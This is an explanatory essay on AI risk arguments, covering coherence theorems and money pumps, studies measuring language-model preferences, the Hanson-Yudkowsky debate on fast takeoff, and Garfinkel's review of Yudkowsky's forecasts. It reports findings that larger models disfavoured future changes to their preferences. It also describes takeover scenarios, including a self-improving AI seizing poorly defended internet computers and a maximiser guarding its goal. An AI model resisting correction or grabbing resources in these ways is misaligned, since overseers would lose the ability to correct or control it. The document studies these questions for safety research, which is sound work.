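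Few people meet a trader like this in everyday life, but inconsistent choices can cause losses even without one. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If the hospital could use ten such machines, buying the transplant saves 29 fewer people than spending the same money on machines. Leaving aside purchases that are too large to divide, an administrator who saves as many people as he can will act as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he finds the idea repellent.

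### Credences and sure losses

Similar arguments apply to credences. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell any number of $1 tickets at prices that match her credences. She charges $0.60 for a ticket that pays out if it rains tomorrow. She charges $0.70 for a ticket that pays out if the organisers cancel a match, with a refund if it stays dry. She charges only $0.20 for a ticket that pays out if it rains *and* they cancel the match. By the rules of probability, this last price should be 0.60 × 0.70 = $0.42. So a customer buys ten of the underpriced tickets from her and sells her ten of each of the others. The customer makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

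Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person is vulnerable to one if and only if their credences break the rules of probability. A related argument shows that people who plan to update by any rule other than Bayes' theorem can also be led into a guaranteed loss.

The physicist Richard Cox derived the same rules in 1946 without using bets. He assumed that a degree of belief is a number, that the number for "A and B" depends only on the numbers for A and for B given A, and that two correct ways of reasoning from the same evidence must agree. With some technical assumptions, these imply that degrees of belief are probabilities, possibly after rescaling. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that Cox's theorem, as usually stated, can fail when there are finitely many possibilities. Stronger assumptions fix this, but they are less obvious than Cox's.

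The bookmaker loses money partly because she buys and sells at the same price. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody should do this in real life, and treats the story as shorthand for a longer argument. A cautious bookmaker might buy rain tickets at $0.40 and sell them at $0.80. If she sets her other prices with the same care, nobody can force a loss on her, and she has no single credence that it will rain. Cox's theorem doesn't apply to her either, since it assumes a single number from the start. These arguments give people good reason to make precise credences consistent, but much less reason to have a precise credence about everything, including the chance that AI causes human extinction.

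Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper object to assigning credences to theories at all. Popper held that scientists learn by proposing bold theories and trying to refute them, and that evidence never makes a theory probable. The more a theory rules out, the more ways it can be wrong, so scientists who wanted high probabilities would choose theories that ruled out almost nothing. David Deutsch, the physicist who defends many worlds, added an argument in 2014. The theory that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion is an explanation, but its denial explains nothing. If credences measured how much a theory has of what scientists want, a 90% credence in the fusion theory would leave its denial with the other 10%, when it has none.

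Deutsch shows that a good theory is more than a probable one. But people also have to make decisions, and an engineer deciding whether to close a bridge needs to know how likely it is to fall. Popperians have a stronger case when they distrust probabilities that nobody can test. Coherence doesn't make such probabilities accurate, because someone who gives catastrophe a 99% chance and survival 1% is just as coherent as someone who gives catastrophe 1% and survival 99%.

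### The step to AI

Money pumps are meant to show how an agent *should* choose. Predicting how an AI will choose requires the further premise that the process that makes it capable also removes behaviour that wastes what it is trying to get. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued along these lines in 2007, when he expected a self-improving AI to find and repair its own vulnerabilities until it maximised expected utility.

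Yudkowsky argues that perfect coherence would take an impossible amount of computation, so even a superintelligence would make mistakes. But he expects people to be too limited to spot them, much as a beginner at chess can't predict where a grandmaster will go wrong, so the AI would look to us like an agent with probabilities and a utility function.

How dangerous a maximiser is depends on its utility function. An AI might value only having a full cup of coffee on a certain desk. After delivering the cup, it could still guard the room to raise the probability that the cup stays there from 99.99% to 99.999%, and it values nothing else that would give it a reason to stop. Together with Yudkowsky's earlier claim that most possible goals leave out much of what people value, this would make a typical maximiser dangerous.

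If the argument works, it rules out the reassuring possibility that an AI could be extremely capable and yet have no strong goals, or have several loose ones that it balances as people do. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would look more like a maximiser as it became more capable, even if nobody had designed it as one.

### Whether coherence predicts anything

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. No money pump works on the robot, because it never gives up anything that has value under this function.

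The same trick makes the man with the pizza coherent, if his utility function gives the highest score to paying a penny and going round in a circle. The disappointed gambler used a mild version of it. So the claim that an advanced AI will look like a utility maximiser is compatible with anything the AI might do. It predicts nothing, and so fails the test in Yudkowsky's own essay on making beliefs pay rent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour. The researcher Richard Ngo concluded on his blog, Thinking Complete (2019), that Shah was broadly right, though he thought the issue was more complex.

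Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a different objection in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, and argued that a system made of rational parts need not maximise anything as a whole. For example, three friends might be choosing a pizza topping. The first ranks onion over pineapple over mushroom, the second ranks pineapple over mushroom over onion, and the third ranks mushroom over onion over pineapple. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but by majority vote the group prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion.

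In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the cited results shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk being worse off for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve such losses. Dutch books concern credences, not preferences. Yudkowsky considers the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to be the real argument. It does give conditions under which one policy is worse than another, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

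Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. It probably wouldn't, so you have what he calls a preferential gap. A money pump can exploit this gap, since you might trade the egg for the album and then the album for the same egg with a scratch on it. But you can protect yourself with a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option you have already turned down. You would then keep the album, and since you have no preference between it and the scratched egg, the policy never makes you act against your preferences.

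If an AI can have gaps and still avoid being exploited, a competent AI need not become a maximiser. Thornley later proposed using gaps for safety, by training an AI to have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that it wouldn't give up anything to influence the timing. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that agents with gaps often have a reason to close them. By committing in advance to favour one option in some situations and the other elsewhere, such an agent can sometimes expect to get more of everything it values. This may be true of some agents, but a further argument is needed to show that training produces them.

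In a discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was struck that Yudkowsky could write with such confidence and disdain and still be wrong, "if this post is right". Another replied that the post did seem wrong, and that the case against completeness would have to be more compelling. In 2022, Ben Garfinkel had already used Yudkowsky's reliance on coherence arguments as an example of overconfidence. Some of the dispute is over words, because Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" loosely for any result that links a kind of self-defeating behaviour to a kind of inconsistency. Even so, in 2017 he presented expected utility as the one structure that all these theorems pointed to, without warning readers that the complete class theorem assumes completeness.

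### Coherence as a result of training

Shah's twitching robot shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from logic alone, but not that real AI systems will resemble the robot. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to describe a connection is by length, the measure Yudkowsky used to compare theories in physics. A utility function for the robot takes as long to write down as a list of its twitches, so calling it a maximiser doesn't shorten the description. "It plays to win" is a far shorter description of a chess program than a list of its moves. The claim that advanced AI will maximise a *simple* utility function does rule out some behaviour, but none of the theorems show that the function will be simple.

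Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She treats coherence as a pressure, because an AI that cares about several things in the world and notices that its choices work against each other has reason, by its own standards, to resolve the conflict. This pressure exists only if the AI has such concerns to begin with, and the twitching robot has none.

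In a summary quoted on Thinking Complete, Yudkowsky says that strong enough optimisation should eliminate any incoherence that people could predict. This fits a reading on which the theorems describe what training selects. Developers score an AI on things like working code or correct answers. A program that edits a file, undoes the edit and runs out of time gets a lower score, so training makes this behaviour rarer. Shah's artificial utility functions are still possible on this reading, but training has no tendency to produce them because developers don't reward behaviour like twitching. Unlike the purely logical argument, this version could turn out to be false, because it implies that contradictions that lower performance become rarer as systems become more capable.

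It also has limits. Training penalises only the contradictions that come up and hurt performance. Evolution shaped people for a very long time and left them with the Allais preferences, presumably because our ancestors rarely met anyone who could exploit them. And a system can be efficient at a task without having any goal beyond it. A chess program wastes few moves, but it won't try to prevent the next game. The case for danger therefore also needs the claim that training on long, open-ended tasks produces goals that reach beyond those tasks. That is plausible, since companies train AI agents to do long jobs for paying customers, and Shah himself took seriously the idea that people would build goal-directed AI because it is useful. But this is an argument about training and markets, and it doesn't depend on the Allais paradox.

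### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can now test some of this on language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for circles like the one in the pizza example. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models' choices about gambles also came closer to expected utility theory. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

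Some of the values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less favourable to future changes to their preferences. These results support Yudkowsky in that coherence increased with capability and some of the resulting preferences were probably ones no developer wanted.

But a utility function fitted to a fixed list may not predict choices outside it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the same kind of statement, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer the first if it is improved. On average, the models' preference rose through all seven versions without a reversal in only 59.5% of the comparisons. The best model, Claude Opus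 4.6 with reasoning turned on, scored 80.1%. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning helped more than size, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%.

The test is strict, since a single small dip makes a whole series fail, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. But when Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same statement directly, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time, so their other choices contradicted their own rankings. Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to remove this sort of visible inconsistency, and larger models in the GPT-5.4 family did not reliably show less of it.

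Both studies asked only for opinions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. This is partly because several models tended to pick whichever option appeared in a certain position. After the researchers excluded the models with the strongest tendency to do this, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for tasks from various occupations, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues rightly argue that choosing by position is incoherent too, but a model that stops doing so has become better at reading the question, which is different from acquiring a goal.

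They also found preferences that training doesn't obviously explain. Models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These findings fit the general worry that training produces dispositions nobody intended, although preferring less tedious work is very different from planning to acquire resources.

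A further experiment, reported in Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), tested whether a model's preferences motivate it to do better work. The researchers worked out how seven models ranked different outcomes, and the rankings predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

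The models could have done better work, since judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. They also didn't ignore the sponsor entirely, because they wrote worse entries when the money would go to a harmful cause. The tasks were short and the sponsor was imaginary, so a model acting over weeks with real resources might behave differently. Still, this is the most serious evidence against reading the rankings in *Utility Engineering* as goals, because a goal should affect how hard an agent works.

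In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail by giving them the same problems repeatedly and separating errors that recurred every time from errors that varied at random. They defined incoherence as the share of error that was random. This share grew the longer a model reasoned or acted. Bigger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. The researchers took this as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

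The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objected that this isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. A model that almost never fails can get the highest possible incoherence score if its few failures are random. One of the researchers replied in a comment that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The method also needs a correct answer to compare with, so it can't yet measure much about the open-ended or hidden goals that Yudkowsky fears.

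## The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson on sudden AI takeoff

Coherence arguments concern what a very capable AI would want. The time people would have to correct an AI that wanted the wrong things depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, meaning one that takes days to months. He and Robin Hanson argued about it in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, and debated again in June 2011 before an audience at Jane Street, a trading firm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

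Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that few events in history would matter as much, and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-written program would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth, and Yudkowsky from a model of what a program could do if it rewrote itself. Enough has happened since 2008 to check some of the predictions they drew from these methods.

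### Hanson's forecast from economic growth

Ten years before the debate, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divided the history of world output into periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gives round figures. The number of hunter-gatherers rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, a roughly 250-fold speedup, and industry cut it to about 15 years, a roughly 60-fold speedup.

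Another jump on the same scale would make world output double in three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a week to a month in his article, which is faster than his figures imply. He also guessed that another jump might already be due, because output doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era.

Hanson also expected very rapid growth, since an economy that doubles every month, as in his scenario, grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of his own scenario objected to the word "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson expected the next jump in growth to come from brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap way of copying skilled workers would speed up almost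 everything. But he expected many firms to own such copies and trade with one another, so that no single machine would outgrow the rest of the world.

Hanson thought history supported him. Early humans had displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking over territory and half from their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it needed to trade with the rest of northern Europe. Hanson attributed the trend to know-how becoming much harder to keep secret.

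Hanson's favourite case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build better ones still. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in a technology that helps improve itself. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which mostly come from a large community of builders and users.

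### Yudkowsky's self-improving program

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed. A small team combines some new insights with published ones and writes a program good enough at programming to improve itself. The improved version is better at programming and improves itself further. Within weeks or hours it can produce technology that would take people decades. He later said that the argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

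Yudkowsky used an investment to explain why the loop mattered. If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the bond brings in $30 over three years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the yearly income grows. The total is *y* = *mt* in the first case and grows exponentially in the second, following *dy/dt* = *my*. He argued that people had improved their tools and knowledge but never the design of their brains, while an AI could also work on its own design.

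Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, and thought steady progress at a speed comfortable for humans very unlikely. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could change some of its own rules for finding rules, but it soon ran out of useful changes and stalled. Yudkowsky compared the difference between stalling and taking off to a nuclear reaction. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 more, the reaction grows about 400-fold in 10,000 rounds, and if each leads to 0.9994, it shrinks by about the same factor.

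Yudkowsky drew several of his reasons from biology. Natural selection is a simple, very slow process with no foresight. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, that amounts to three yes-or-no choices in a generation. Yet selection produced the human brain. The brain's design can't be very long, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky took at least 90% of that to be junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body. By that measure the brain is simpler than Windows Vista. He guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build a mind.

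Yudkowsky found another reason in the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and it took a few million years to evolve, but humans build things that chimpanzees can't begin to understand. Evolution evidently hadn't run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Yudkowsky saw nothing special about the human level and plenty of flaws in human thinking, so he didn't expect returns to start diminishing just above that level.

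In *Hard Takeoff*, from December 2008, he added that enough hardware already existed. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons, and he suspected that a midsize cluster of computers, with the right design, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might also take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, that could be enough to turn stalled self-improvement into explosive self-improvement. In a comment under one of Hanson's posts, he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop, perhaps even one from 1996. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it.

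### Weak points in the model

The genome shows that a short description can grow into a brain, but not that a short program can grow into a competent adult, because a child still spends about twenty years learning from other people. Hanson thought that most of a mind's power lay in this learned content. Humans 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power over the world. He said that if someone left a group of humans with better-designed brains alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have everything our ancestors worked out. On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes largely from what each species can pass on, and an AI alone in a basement would have to catch up with a whole civilisation.

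He also denied that visible flaws make a design easy to improve, since a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

The equation *dy/dt* = *my* describes a fast takeoff or a slow one depending on *m*, as one reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out. If *m* is 5% a year, the AI's ability doubles every fourteen years. In the more general version, *dy/dt* = *my*^*a*, each doubling takes longer than the last if *a* is below 1; if *a* is above 1, each is quicker until something limits growth. Recursion alone doesn't determine *m* or *a*. Hanson said that real economies contain dozens of such loops and many things that slow them down, and that together these usually produce ordinary exponential growth.

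Yudkowsky said that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, and another reader asked how he could call a gentle one unlikely. He answered that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing where an asteroid will go. He argued that speeds that suit humans are a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI would probably miss them. The reader replied that an AI doesn't start from a random point in that range, because human programmers build it, perhaps over many years, and it depends on the human economy for parts. This is a serious gap in Yudkowsky's argument, which explains why an AI might eventually leave the human timescale but not why it would do so before anyone noticed.

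### The quarrel over method

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for ordinary projects such as student essays. Engineers can calculate a rocket's flight to the moon, even if nobody has flown there before, because they understand every part well enough. He thought AI was different from both. In *The Weak Inside View*, he argues that a trend is a poor guide when something changes the causes behind it, and that people who appeal to past cases will only argue about which ones are similar. The best they can do is think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

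Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers had produced the trend, he said, so progress ought to speed up if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, regardless of the past trend. A commenter objected that chip designers already used computers heavily and needed more help from them with each generation just to keep the pace steady, because the easy improvements had already been made. Yudkowsky's conclusion may still hold for a millionfold speedup, but he had not considered every cause of the trend.

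Hanson replied that everyone reasons with abstractions, by which he meant ways of grouping things that ignore some of their features. A hammer is like a lightning rod to someone caught in a storm, and like a paperweight to someone who wants to keep papers still. Thousands of researchers had tried out the abstractions of growth economics on real cases for decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own, such as "optimisation power" and "recursion", and few others had used them. Hanson called remote matters "just the wrong place to try new things". Because it is easy to invent a theory that fits the past, he wanted people to test new ideas on familiar matters first.

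Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the rise of human intelligence using only ideas tested before there were humans. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have managed it. This concession is awkward because a rule that relies on tested ideas will fail when something really is new, as Yudkowsky claimed AI would be. But the rule could still be right on average if people believe they are facing something unprecedented far more often than they are.

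The choice of past cases, or reference class, was just as hard to settle. Hanson put AI in a class with the arrival of humans, farming and industry because those three had each sped up growth. Yudkowsky complained that calling all of these "singularities" nearly assumed the conclusion. He thought only the origin of life and the rise of human minds were comparable in scale, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept that list instead. With two or three cases in either class, there was too little data to choose between them. Hanson himself gave a probability between a quarter and a half that his series of growth speedups would fail to continue roughly as before.

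In a comment under *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, a later post by Yudkowsky, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said the important question was how well grounded the abstractions are. He held the same view years later in *Vet Abstractions*, where he called the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

By that standard, parts of Hanson's own forecast were also poorly grounded. Economists have tested their ideas about trade, copying and common standards in many industries. But they have only two past jumps from one era of growth to the next to study, and the size of the older jump depends on guesses about prehistoric population.

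### What has happened since

Hanson was right about computing power. He had said in 2011 that AI advances when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. In 2012 AlexNet, a program for recognising images, beat its rivals by a wide margin using an old method, a neural network, which learns by adjusting a very large number of connections. Training on graphics chips allowed the network to be much bigger than before. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a point-by-point review from 2023, the computing power used to train leading systems then doubled about every six months until 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times in eight years. Yudkowsky's remark about a desktop from 1996 would not have led a reader to expect this growth.

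Ideas also spread between projects much more easily than Yudkowsky had predicted. He had seen at conferences that every team had its own design, and thought that improvements to one AI would be of little use to another. He wrote that even two copies of the same program looking at the same apple would form thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many designs and then settle on a few. Most leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer, and engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another. They can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging their numerical weights. Several large companies sell models of similar ability, and rivals usually match a new model within months.

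Yudkowsky better predicted what the successful systems would be like. Hanson had praised Cyc, Lenat's project to type millions of facts about the world into a database by hand, which Yudkowsky dismissed as containing almost no real knowledge. Language models are not derived from Cyc. Brain emulation, which Hanson thought slightly more likely to come first, is still remote. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could automate a job like biology research without a mind able to learn many other jobs. The leading models are general, as he expected, whereas he took Hanson to be expecting many specialised systems.

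It is harder to judge who was right about the importance of human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned within days to play Go better than any human, without studying human games. Yudkowsky said that this looked much more like his hypothesis than Hanson's, because the program had not needed the skill that people had built up over centuries. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models later got most of their information from human writing, which fits Hanson's view that content matters. But a fairly simple program learned from that writing in months, whereas Hanson had thought that people would need to enter a great deal of knowledge by hand before a machine could read for itself.

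Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson overall. In a later discussion he claimed that Hanson's view ruled out a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that such systems were simpler and more general than even he had argued. The 2023 review found no clear statement in the book of the argument he said he had made, that simple designs would work across many subjects. He had predicted breadth and that a few insights would suffice, but neither is quite the same as predicting simplicity.

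The review concludes that Hanson did a little better, though someone who cares a lot about Cyc could call it a draw. That seems fair. Hanson's best forecasts, about shared designs and competition, came from the well-tested part of economics. His forecasts about Cyc relied on Lenat's judgement, and those about emulation relied on projected trends in scanning and hardware. Yudkowsky's worst forecasts came from drawing precise lessons about computers from the evolution of the brain. A commenter on the review was more critical of both men, arguing that if people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after the time is up, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. In 2022, a year before the review, Ben Garfinkel had included Yudkowsky's side of the debate in a list of Yudkowsky's overconfident forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

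In 2008, Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would count against his view. He wrote that if programmers pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without the AI improving itself, that "would count as a hit against me to some degree". This is close to what happened. He also said that programmers shouldn't be able to push an AI well past the human level without causing an intelligence explosion. That prediction is still open, because he expected the explosion to begin only once AI could do AI research.

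### Christiano's slow takeoff

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his 2022 account of the later dispute, Scott Alexander observes that Hanson's ideas about uploaded brains had come to seem less relevant, and that Paul Christiano had taken over as the leading defender of gradual change. Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had made his case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

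Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one would already be worth a lot of money, so companies would use it, and progress would speed up in visible stages. This argument doesn't depend on brain emulation or a theory of growth eras. In reply to the chimpanzee comparison, he argued that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every step, so they will have picked up the smaller gains along the way.

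In conversations with Christiano in late 2021, Yudkowsky answered that economic output was the wrong thing to watch, because regulations and slow institutions could keep AI from showing up much in the statistics until it was too late. He also thought that history contained real thresholds, and that a smooth curve for some measure chosen in hindsight didn't mean anyone would have predicted what came later.

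Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction on which they clearly differed, but settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the probability that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. By Bayes' rule, this should at least double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, to the extent that his estimate came from that view. But this is a single event that neither man expected, and fast improvement in mathematics can come from a large industry as easily as from a program in a basement.

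### Takeoff in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so AI is partly improving itself, as Yudkowsky described. But this is happening inside large companies with enormous computing clusters, and world output is still growing at an ordinary rate. Writing code is only one part of research, which also includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. If coding took up half of researchers' time and AI did it instantly, research would go twice as fast.

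Recent forecasts are mostly about what will happen once AI can do all of this work. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated how much software would then improve with no increase in hardware. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in under one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years' worth would. In the AI 2027 scenario, published the same year, AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence within about a year. Progress in these forecasts is much faster than everyday experience suggests, but slower than the takeoff over hours or weeks that Yudkowsky first had in mind.

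Davidson and Houlden's method draws on both sides of the debate. They take Yudkowsky's loop and try to measure it as an economist would, by estimating how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. This number corresponds to the exponent *a* above. Their central estimate is slightly more than 1, which means that progress would accelerate, but the plausible range extends well above and below 1. The 2008 disagreement has therefore narrowed to a quantity that researchers can estimate, though not yet precisely enough to tell whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

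Hanson's objection to a *local* takeoff also depends on how fast AI progresses. Rivals have kept up so far because copying an advance takes a few months and the leader doesn't get far in that time. If progress became twelve times faster and copying still took three months, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by three years of progress at today's pace.

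## Garfinkel's 2022 review of Yudkowsky's forecasts

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that included Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson as one of six examples. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of a percent, which he called extremely high. He advised people to read Yudkowsky's arguments but objected to their adopting his conclusion on trust.

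### "Death with Dignity"

Garfinkel wrote most of the post after reading Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Jeffrey Ladish summarises Yudkowsky's argument in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In Ladish's summary, Yudkowsky thinks humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He thinks people should try to raise the log odds of survival by aiming to die with dignity. Because of the date, many readers wondered how much of the essay was a joke. A colleague of Yudkowsky's replied, with his approval, that only the title and one answer near the end were jokes.

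The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, which counts as one bit of dignity. Raising it from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by only 1.04, or about 0.06 bits. Someone with almost no hope can therefore make progress by this measure. A commenter noticed that maximising log odds can conflict with wanting to survive. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the gamble's average log odds are those of a 0.3% chance, so someone maximising log odds would choose the certain 0.5%. This is an odd goal for a defender of expected utility, though Yudkowsky probably meant it as a way to stay motivated and not as an exact rule.

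Ladish found the framing depressing, while another reader said the essay had persuaded them to start working on alignment. One commenter wrote that if Yudkowsky and his institute thought this was the most likely future, the commenter did too, because their reasoning had seemed very good whenever the commenter could examine it. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) calls this epistemic deferring, as opposed to going along with people because they are in charge.

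Garfinkel pointed out that the essay contained no substantial new arguments, and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect under another author's name. He feared that if its near-certainty spread and was wrong, funders might neglect other dangers, newcomers might become anxious and alienated, outsiders might take the community for a cult, and somebody might do something drastic and harmful. Yudkowsky's colleagues didn't all share his outlook. When one of them surveyed the institute's researchers in 2021, only five answered, and they put the probability of a very bad outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

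### Nanotechnology and early AI

Garfinkel's oldest example dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010". He thought that people were virtually certain to misuse it, that it could destroy the planet, and that the only way out was to build a superintelligence first. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005, for building one and proposed an institution to do the work. He helped to found the Singularity Institute the following year.

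In 2001, when Yudkowsky was 21 or 22, his institute's best guess was that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also started designing a programming language, Flare, for building the AI. The foreword to the documentation, "Earth Needs Flare", promised that people would use the language to solve problems they couldn't realistically solve in any other. Garfinkel wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had written the foreword, and hadn't evaluated the language himself. But he could find little in the institute's technical work from those years that had been useful to later AI developers.

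Yudkowsky described an unpublished theory of AI in a guide for would-be programmers, written no later than 2005, when he was at most 26. He wrote that the theory might let the institute manage with very few people, if they were brilliant.

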